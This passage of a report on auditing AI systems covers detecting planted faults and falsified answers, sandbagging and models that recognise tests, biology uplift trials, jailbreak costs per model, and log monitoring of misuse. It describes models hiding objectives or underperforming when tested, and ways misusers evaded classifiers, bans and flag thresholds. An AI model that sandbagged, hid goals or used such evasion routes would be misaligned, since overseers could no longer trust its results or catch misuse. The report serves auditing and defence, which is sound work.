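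When the auditor has to detect falsified answers, more queries may not make up for limited access to the model. In this task, the developer sometimes reports the model's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, which is chance, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the network, because a reported "yes" looks the same whichever input it came from. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last internal layer another 0.06, and the first internal layer, which is closest to the input, another 0.05. A second source of answers might have helped even without access to the network's internals, but the experiment did not give the auditor one.

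These exchange rates apply to faults like the ones the auditor trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tried their lie detectors on new kinds of lie, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For one new kind, choosing a wrong answer under pressure to avoid harm, the detectors for two of the models did no better than chance. More data often made the results slightly worse. The detectors had probably learned the signs of a model following an instruction to lie, which may not appear when a model lies for some other reason. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would face the same problem.

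### Whether black-box access is enough

The results on access seem to conflict. The best tools in AuditBench were black-box, and white-box tools sometimes made the agent worse. Yet Goyal and colleagues could not detect falsified answers at all from the model's predictions alone. In an earlier exercise at Anthropic, three of four human teams found an objective that colleagues had hidden in a model, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

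AuditBench compares tools with each other, so its results don't show that black-box access is enough. The best black-box tool still failed in 42% of runs, and far more often on the hardest models. The white-box tools, as this agent used them, did not fix these failures.

The AuditBench agent could also drop the chat format or write the start of the target's answer, and many public chatbots allow neither. An outside auditor with a normal account should expect results closer to the 35.5% for ordinary chat.

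Much of the remaining difference in results comes from the kind of fault. A model's bias towards one country will appear in its answers if the auditor raises the right subject, so a tool that tries many subjects works well. A falsified yes-or-no answer looks no different from a true one, so the auditor needs to see how the model produced it or compare it with another answer.

Casper and colleagues asked for access to both the inside of the model and the material around it, and these experiments give more support to the second request. The agent that checked fine-tuning jobs did not see any weights or activations. It improved because it could read the training data and use it to question the model. The successful teams in the Anthropic exercise had both the weights and the training data, so their result doesn't show which mattered more. If an auditor can get only one, the training data looks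 like the better choice for finding a planted behaviour, provided that the developer hands over the real data.

### How closely planted faults resemble real ones

All these detection rates are for faults that researchers planted, usually by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which may make the faults too easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of models before and after such training as they processed random web text. The differences revealed the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated to it. A model trained on false facts about baking, for instance, showed traces of words such as "culinary". An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only chat with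 the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Real faults may leave fainter traces than planted ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting matters. They used seven methods to plant the same three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that each version of a quirk showed up about equally often, then tried to detect it with several white-box tools.

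The results varied widely with how the quirk was planted. An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, led to the right quirk 41% of the time on average. That fell to about 11% when the researchers mixed the quirk into one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a real fault might arise, and to 16% when they trained a fresh model on the answers of one that already had the quirk. The tools also did better when they could compare the model with a version that lacked the quirk. A developer who hides something in a model from the start may have no such version to give the auditor.

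Planting a fault can also damage the model, which makes the fault harder to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined a published set of models with hidden decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. These models had become worse at ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules by a gentler method, the rules tended to become easier to find in the models whose general abilities recovered most. They searched for the rules with the *logit lens*, a white-box tool that translates a model's activations into words.

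The bias can therefore run in either direction, and the detection rate from one set of planted faults is weak evidence of how well a tool finds real ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on faults planted in several ways. An auditor who plans to rely on a tool could run the same test on copies of the system under audit, including some with nothing wrong.

A better check uses a real fault that is already known to exist. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese language models that censor political subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often give false answers on these subjects but sometimes answer correctly, so they must hold more correct information than they usually give. The researchers asked two models from the Qwen3 family 90 questions on such subjects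 and tried to elicit true answers.

Several techniques that worked on planted faults also worked on the censored models. Having the model continue plain text outside the chat format worked well on these two models and on three much larger ones. Over ten answers, the smaller model revealed 73% of the known facts after further training on general examples of honesty that didn't mention China, up from 26% before. Having the target write the user's side of the conversation was the second-best tool on AuditBench's planted faults, at 53.2%, but on the censored models it produced answers that were less honest than those from asking the question directly.

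No technique got rid of the false answers completely. Casademunt and colleagues also knew from the start which subjects the models had learned to hide, an advantage that an auditor of a suspect model would lack.

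## Testing what a system can do for a wrongdoer and whether its safeguards hold

Users can misuse a system that has no planted fault. A chatbot that explains laboratory methods well to a student can explain them just as well to someone who wants to make a weapon. Only the model's ability and the company's safeguards limit how much help that person gets.

An auditor has to test what a system can do for a wrongdoer separately from whether its safeguards hold. If a public chatbot refuses a set of questions about viruses, the auditor learns that the refusals work on those questions, but not whether the model knows the answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that the safeguards on a finished product can hide what the model is able to do. Testers therefore need a version with the safeguards switched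 off to measure ability, and the product as customers get it to measure the safeguards.

### Question sets, expert probing and uplift trials

There are three main ways to test what a model could do for a wrongdoer. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that each makes assumptions about who the wrongdoer is, and that testers often don't state those assumptions.

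| Method | The wrongdoer it assumes | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question set | Someone who can ask an expert's question and act on the answer | About $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology sets, which testers can rerun on each new model | Whether the model knows as much as experts do |
| Expert probing | Someone with an expert's knowledge and the patience to keep asking | Specialists' time, again for each model | How much help a skilled user can get |
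| Uplift trial | Someone like the participants, often a novice | $1.9 million for the largest laboratory trial | How much better people do with the model than without it |

The Virology Capabilities Test, the cheaper of the two question sets, asks about practical problems in virus laboratories. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), leading models score about 52% on it and human experts about 22%. When models did worse than experts on such tests, a company could cite the low score as evidence that its model was not dangerous. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that this argument no longer works because models now beat experts on most of these tests.

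A high score is harder to interpret than a low one. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask and may miss wrong answers. Researchers don't yet know how closely the scores match what people can do in a laboratory. A project described in UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* is meant to find out.

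In expert probing, specialists talk to the model and follow up whatever looks worrying. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) uses automated test results to point its experts towards areas worth exploring. An expert can recognise a dangerous answer that any prepared set of questions would have missed. But probing has no comparison group, so the expert has to guess whether a wrongdoer could have found the same thing in a textbook. Experts may also unknowingly fill gaps in the model's advice that would have stopped a novice.

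In an uplift trial, researchers give some participants the model and others only existing tools, such as internet search, and compare how well the two groups do. The result applies best to wrongdoers who resemble the participants. Zhang proposes that testers write down six attributes of the wrongdoer before they start: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A trial could then show that a model gives novices little extra help without anyone mistaking the result for evidence about a government laboratory. Anthropic made a similar distinction in February 2026, when it acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

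### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in how to use language models. They then randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

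The participants came to a fully equipped laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. The group with models could use any that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered. The safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were off, so the trial tested ability and not safeguards.

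Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance as success at all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Four of the 77 participants with models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the models about 76% of the time.

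The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across the tasks.

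Too few people in either group finished the core tasks for the main result to prove that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. To get more out of the data, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. It estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right) from 0.74 to 2.62. So a large average benefit is unlikely, but the trial is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

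Some participants benefited little from the models they had. Forty per cent never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did no better at the cell-growing task than those who used them less.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers simplified some of the tasks and provided the laboratory and materials, which a wrongdoer would have to obtain. It was harder in others, because a determined wrongdoer could work for longer than eight weeks and build better tools around the model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also disclose that one of their funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which they consulted on the design but which had no authority over it.

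### How quickly the result aged

METR counted four new leading models released during the trial. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, the models participants had used for most of the trial were well behind the best.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis, suggests that this matters a good deal. The researchers re-examined participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them went on to succeed. That looked like a failure of hands-on skill, which a chatbot would struggle to teach.

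Many of those 56, however, had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues counted what participants put into their last attempt, only 29 had chosen both the right pieces and a method that could work. By that count, the success rate at the hands-on stage was as high as 12 in 29 (41%), instead of 12 in 56 (21%). The models had often given bad advice on the part of the task where they should have been most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. We can't tell from this how well novices would do with a 2026 model, but the old result is a poor guide.

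The type of task matters as well as the age of the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the hardest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 among the models in that study. Participants in the laboratory trial had the same three, so a better generation of models cannot explain the gap between the two results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests the gap may mean that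 models help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

In the computer-based trial, models working alone often did better than novices using them. An uplift trial measures a person and a model together, so it can understate how much the model would help someone who let it do the work. This problem should matter more as models take over more of a task from the user.

In a newer, much smaller trial from November 2026, the company Reflection tested whether releasing its model Beam would add to the risk from models already available. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices used either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, and the plans made with Beam scored lower. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study covered only one virus and no laboratory work. The trial also compared Beam only with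 another model. A company that tests each new model against the most capable one on the market could find no added risk every time, even as the help available to novices kept growing. Including a group with internet access but no AI model would make it possible to measure the total help that a model gives.

METR proposes running a full laboratory trial about every six months and using quicker tests for the releases in between. It sees finding staff as a bigger obstacle than money, since the 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year, while adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if the results are worrying. A company that has published its model's weights can't do that, because anyone may already have a copy and can remove the safeguards.

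Newer models are increasingly able to tell when someone is testing them, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that a model that recognises an uplift trial may underperform in it. A poor result could then reflect the test rather than the model's ability. The human auditors who tried to identify sandbagging models failed because of the same problem.

### The price of a jailbreak

Once a model can do something dangerous, an auditor needs to know how hard its safeguards are to get around. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, attacked four leading models under the same conditions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program generated 1,000 combinations of them for the random search, and experts chose 500 for the expert-guided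 search.

They tried the combinations on harmful requests in five risk areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They call a jailbreak *universal* if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. Someone who finds such a jailbreak can reuse it for many questions, which makes it much more useful than a trick that worked once.

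| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | In 500 expert-guided attempts | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

In the random search, 6.3% of combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the expert-guided search, those shares rose to 77% and 46%. But across the ten pairings of these two models with the five areas, the success rates ranked almost identically in both searches, with a correlation of 0.93. An auditor with little money could therefore use a random search to find the weakest areas and save the experts for those.

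The dollar figure makes it possible to compare models. It estimates what someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit would spend to find a jailbreak by searching at random. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, explains that the figure measures how hard an attack is to find, not its market price. An attacker with no toolkit would have to build one first, while a skilled attacker could spend less than the average. The launch statement also describes Grok 4.5's $58 as the cost of an attack that works in every area tested. The technical report supports a weaker claim, since a jailbreak counted if it was universal in one area, and the expert-guided search found none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

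The comparison with the previous version of Grok shows why an auditor should look at each area separately. Expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3. The newer model had none in biology, but at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas. A company could truthfully announce that it had fixed its biological safeguards even though the model as a whole had become easier to misuse.

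### What the two zeros support

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that these models resist a class of attack that works on their competitors. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also scored zero, so the results are less likely to be luck. But the zeros cover less than the table suggests at first glance.

None of the 1,000 random attempts succeeded, so by the rule of three, the true share of universal jailbreaks among the combinations FAR.AI could have drawn is probably below 0.3%. There are more than 100 million such combinations, so if the program drew evenly from all of them, there could still be some 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The 500 expert-guided attempts do not tighten this limit because they were not random.

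All of these combinations also come from the same 67 building blocks. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive. A patient attacker would use them. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that experts at the UK AI Security Institute who adapted their attacks eventually broke every system they tested, though the time they needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. Safeguards that withstand the common jailbreaks may therefore stop people who copy and recombine known tricks but only slow down people who invent new ones.

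Because of the 75% threshold, the table would also leave out a jailbreak that worked on half the requests in an area, even though a wrongdoer might need only one answer. So a model with no universal jailbreaks may still have given harmful answers during the test.

FAR.AI's launch statement calls the result "not a certificate of safety", and FAR.AI meant the *Minimal Standard*, which it published with the leaderboard, as a floor. A model that fails has a weakness that other companies already know how to fix, but a model can pass and still have weaknesses that nobody has tried to exploit. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang's taxonomy paper quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. His claim is slightly too strong for known attacks but right for attacks that nobody has thought of.

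The model with the weakest safeguards may matter more to the public than the one with the strongest, because a wrongdoer refused by one chatbot can try another. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported that, in a separate test in May 2026, attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. A jailbreak published for the previous version still worked unchanged. An auditor hired by one company may find its safeguards excellent but learn little about whether wrongdoers can get help elsewhere.

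### Other ways to score a safeguard

Developers replace their models so often that a leaderboard from July is already partly out of date. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, covers models from November 2026. It measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

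These percentages are not comparable with FAR.AI's counts because Gray Swan counts an attempt as a break if it succeeds on one request, while FAR.AI counts a jailbreak only if it works on most requests in an area. Even at a success rate of 1.4% per attempt, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Neither measure accounts for how much harm a successful jailbreak allows. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed grading jailbreaks by severity, much as security researchers grade flaws in ordinary software. The grade would depend on how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). An auditor could then treat one easy jailbreak that gives expert help with a weapon as worse than a dozen that produce information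 already available in a library.

A safeguard can also fail by blocking harmless requests. A chatbot that refused every request would have no jailbreaks, but it would be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones, including a test of whether the refusals hold under common attacks. An auditor who reports only the share of attacks that a safeguard blocks leaves out its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests it also blocks. A company under pressure to improve the reported number could do so by making its model refuse legitimate requests from biology students and network engineers.

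### From a test result to a decision

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from early 2025, sets out five steps for deciding whether a system's safeguards are good enough:

1. **State the requirement.** The company turns a rule for users, such as a ban on cyberattacks, into a requirement on its safeguards, and says which wrongdoers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
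2. **List the safeguards.** These include measures that keep a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, measures that keep wrongdoers from using the system at all, and measures that keep the other two working over time.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can come from red-teaming, fixed sets of test requests or automated attacks. Third parties should either collect the evidence or assess what the company collected.
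4. **Plan to reassess.** New jailbreaks appear after release, so the company needs to repeat the tests regularly.
5. **Decide whether it all suffices.** The company writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it. It shares this with outside reviewers and, where possible, publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

Suppose a company requires that a novice with $1,000 be unable to find a universal jailbreak in any of FAR.AI's five risk areas. Grok 4.5 would fail, because finding one cost $58 on average. Claude Fable 5 would pass for the attacks that FAR.AI tried, but the auditor would need other evidence about attacks that adapt. If the system instead had to withstand a criminal group with skilled staff and six months, the leaderboard would be nearly irrelevant, and the auditor would need experts with time to keep trying.

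The list in the second step often shows that a test covered only part of the defence. A leaderboard that counts harmful answers tests refusals and filters, but not whether the company would notice a customer making hundreds of suspicious attempts, or whether a banned customer could quickly open a new account. A model with mediocre refusals but quick, reliable account bans might be harder to misuse than its score suggests.

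The five steps don't specify how demanding a company's requirement should be, so a company can follow them all and still choose a requirement it knows it will meet. An auditor should therefore examine the requirement before the results. The AI Security Institute's follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, gives an example of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing out the argument makes a weak requirement easier to spot, because the company has to explain how meeting it would keep the risk low.

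An auditor can learn only what could happen from a test, even if the requirement is demanding and the test is well run. The auditor cannot infer from 385 working jailbreaks that any customer of Grok 4.5 has used one, or from a result of zero that nobody has got harmful help from Claude Fable 5. Some wrongdoers never need a jailbreak, because each of their questions looks harmless by itself. Others fail at a later stage that no chatbot could help them with. To find out what people have done with a system, an auditor has to examine the records of its use.

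## Examining records of how a system has been used

A company that runs a chatbot usually keeps records of what customers ask and how the model answers, and many police databases record each search an officer makes. These logs are too long for anyone to read in full, very little of what they contain is misuse, and people who misuse a system often try to look like ordinary users.

### The steps of a log audit

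1. **Find out what the system records.** A chatbot's log may hold the customer's messages, the model's answers, any commands the model ran, the time, and account details such as the internet address and payment method. The auditor also needs to know how long the company keeps each item and who can delete it. Developers don't always design logs with audits in mind. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that developers commonly logged performance but not measures of fairness or privacy.
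2. **Flag suspicious records automatically.** The company's monitor, usually a classifier, flags conversations that score above a threshold.
3. **Sample the unflagged records.** The auditor draws some of the remaining conversations at random to find out what the monitor missed.
4. **Have people review both groups.** Reviewers read the flagged and sampled conversations and decide which are misuse. They should not know which ones the monitor flagged, since they may read a flagged conversation more suspiciously.
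5. **Link accounts.** Investigators look for accounts that share payment cards, internet addresses, software or unusual phrases, because one person may use dozens.
6. **Check what the company did.** The auditor finds out whether the company closed the accounts, fixed the weakness and noticed if the same people came back.

An investigation can begin with a flag, but Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also lists leads from the company's own enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources.

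### Why most flags are false

Suppose 100 of a company's million conversations are misuse. Its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, which would be a good result in most of the experiments with planted faults. The monitor flags 90 of the misuse conversations and 9,999 of the harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its 10,089 flags are correct.

A second stage of review helps a great deal. The table shows the results if a slower, more careful reviewer with the same two error rates checks every flagged conversation.

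| Stage | Misuse conversations | Harmless conversations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged again by the second reviewer | 81 | 100 | 45% |

At five minutes each, people would need about 840 hours to read all the monitor's flags, but only 15 hours to read those left after the second stage. However, the second stage raises the number of real cases missed from 10 to 19 out of 100.

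The table probably overstates how well the second stage works. The harmless conversations that reach it are the ones the monitor wrongly flagged, such as a novelist's questions about poison or a security engineer's about malware, and the second reviewer may wrongly flag them too. If it does so for 20% of them, about 2,000 false alarms remain and precision is only 4%. An auditor should therefore measure the second reviewer's errors on conversations the monitor has already flagged, not on ordinary ones.

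Judging whole accounts also raises precision. Suppose the million conversations come from 50,000 accounts with 20 conversations each, and 20 of those accounts produced five misuse conversations each. If the company investigates only accounts with at least three flags, it will catch nearly all 20 offenders. An innocent account has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of collecting three flags by accident, so there will be about 50 false alarms, and more than a quarter of the investigations will find real misuse. This assumes that false alarms fall at random, but in practice an innocent security engineer will set off the monitor every week. An offender who spreads the work over many accounts will also stay below three flags per account unless investigators link those accounts first.

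### Estimating what the monitor missed

A company that reviews only flagged conversations can calculate the precision of its flagging but not its detection rate. If it finds 90 cases of misuse, it can't tell whether there were 100 in total or 10,000. It can find out only by examining unflagged conversations too.

In the example, the monitor left 989,911 conversations unflagged. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 of them at random and reviewers find no misuse. By the rule of three, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the unflagged conversations are misuse. But 0.1% of 989,911 is about 990 conversations, and the monitor caught only 90, so its detection rate could be as low as 8%. If reviewers found no misuse in a sample of 30,000, that lower limit would rise to about 48%.

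The auditor can read fewer conversations by sampling unevenly. Conversations that scored just below the threshold are more likely to be misuse than the rest, so the auditor might read one in ten of those and one in a thousand of the others. Each case of misuse found in the first group then counts as ten in the estimate, and each in the second as a thousand. The auditor still needs to sample the lower-scoring conversations, because they include any kind of misuse the monitor was never trained to recognise. But a single case found there adds a thousand to the estimate, so the detection rate for very rare misuse will stay uncertain.

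A sample also can't reveal misuse that reviewers don't recognise. They are most likely to miss it when each conversation looks innocent by itself, as several cases that AI companies have published show.

### What AI companies have found in their logs

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, to spread more easily and evade the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

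The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, so an auditor testing the safeguard would have recorded a success. But investigators looked further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developers routed traffic through the United States to hide its origin. When they expected Claude to refuse a request, they sent it to a competitor's model.

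Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay network, but the operator had access again within days. Within weeks the developers were working from new accounts under new identities, and Claude was writing much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, a job the developers had described as fixing excessive refusals. Auditors who stopped reviewing records at the ban would have wrongly concluded that the case was solved.

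In another case, an app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that they were talking to real people. About three-quarters of the profiles were Claude playing a character. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 such characters, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation showed that users were paying to talk to someone they believed was human, so a reviewer could have read hundreds of conversations and marked them all harmless. Most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access, which Anthropic often catches through signs of account abuse rather than through what people write.

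The published cases vary in how the company noticed them and in how much it reveals about their duration.

| Case | How Anthropic noticed | Published duration |
|---|---|---|
| Platform for virus researchers | A classifier blocked a grant application | No start date; running again days after the ban |
| Pro-Russian content for a radio station in the Central African Republic | A tip from investigators at the All Eyes on Wagner project | Daily output, with no start date |
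| Fake grassroots political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | Several sessions, with no dates |
| Software for a Russian swarm of attack drones | An internal investigation into weapons work | From mid-May 2026 to August at the latest |
| A hacker attacking European political parties | Not stated | One month on stolen access keys |

The time between the start of misuse and its detection is among the most useful numbers an auditor could have, because it limits how much harm the misuser could do. A company that detects every case, but only after six months, may still be too late to prevent the harm. An auditor should ask for the dates of the first misuse, the first flag and the ban in every case, including the unpublished ones.

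Tips can also serve as a rough test of a company's monitor, because outsiders find misuse by different means, as they did with the radio operation and the Kenyan posts. If a company had received 20 accurate tips and its monitor had already flagged the accounts in five of them, the monitor's detection rate for that sort of misuse would be about 25%. This estimate takes little work, but it would be biased, since outsiders mostly notice operations that publish something.

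### When the log holds only part of the operation

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, partly using AI models that ran on the operators' own computers. OpenAI learned about most of this only because the user had pasted the reports into ChatGPT.

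OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation of AI-written social media posts that promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, which published an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. None of the articles on the institute's website came from OpenAI's models. Investigators checked a sample of 36 and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the research centre behind another Russian campaign had employees who wrote much of its material themselves and apparently did not know whom they worked for.

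In all three cases, the log helped investigators start examining the operation but was a poor measure of its size, and it can also be a poor measure of the harm. OpenAI found messages suggesting that a romance scam run from Cambodia was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but could not verify this because the main evidence was what the scammers had typed. An auditor who wants to know how much victims lost needs bank records or police reports.

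### What a published case can support

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Readers therefore can't tell from the reports how common any kind of misuse is, or whether it is growing. If one company reports more cases than another, it may have more misuse, better investigators or a greater willingness to publish. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a much broader set that still includes only the people it caught.

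Commercial interest may affect the choice too. In a long part of its September report, Anthropic accuses Chinese competitors of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 likewise describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning. Both companies lose money from this kind of misuse, so they have a strong reason to look for it and talk about it.

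The reports are still good evidence that particular kinds of misuse occur, and they are more convincing when a company admits a failure. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude helped one Chinese security office across many sessions without any safeguard intervening. An auditor with contextual access should ask for the full list of investigations, including unpublished ones and those the company closed without acting, and draw a random sample from it.

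### Studying usage without reading conversations

Most conversations in a log are private and harmless, so companies have reason to limit how many their staff read. In 2024, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described a system for this purpose, in *Clio*. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted.
2. The system converts the summaries into lists of numbers that place similar ones close together, and groups them into clusters.
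3. A language model writes a title and description for each cluster, under instructions to leave out anything that could identify a person.
4. The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts, and arranges the others in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

An analyst might see what share of conversations concern writing cover letters, without seeing any of the letters. The researchers tested the method on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

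Clio's main advantage for an auditor is that nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. It revealed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each request looked acceptable by itself, but the accounts used very similar prompts, so Clio put them in the same cluster. Comparing Clio's results with those of existing classifiers also revealed groups of harmless conversations that the classifiers tended to flag, such as ones about fights in *Dungeons & Dragons*.

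Clio discards small clusters to protect privacy, which makes it much better suited to finding large, repetitive operations than rare and dangerous ones. It will discard a lone user's questions about a nerve agent. The 100 misuse conversations in the earlier example might belong to ten different kinds of misuse, each with too few conversations to appear.

Its privacy protection also depends partly on the language model following its instructions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, 2025) replaces that reliance with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. The system adds random noise so that no single conversation can change the published result by more than a small amount. The noise protects users better but necessarily makes a single dangerous conversation even harder to see. A company that relies on such summaries still needs flags and a random sample to find rare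 misuse.

### What police search logs revealed

An auditor looking for operator misuse examines what authorised staff did with the system. Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that use machine learning to read licence plates and recognise vehicles. A police officer can search for a car across cameras belonging to thousands of agencies. The system logs each search and the reason the officer types in. Since 2025, journalists and campaigners have obtained large numbers of these logs through public records requests.

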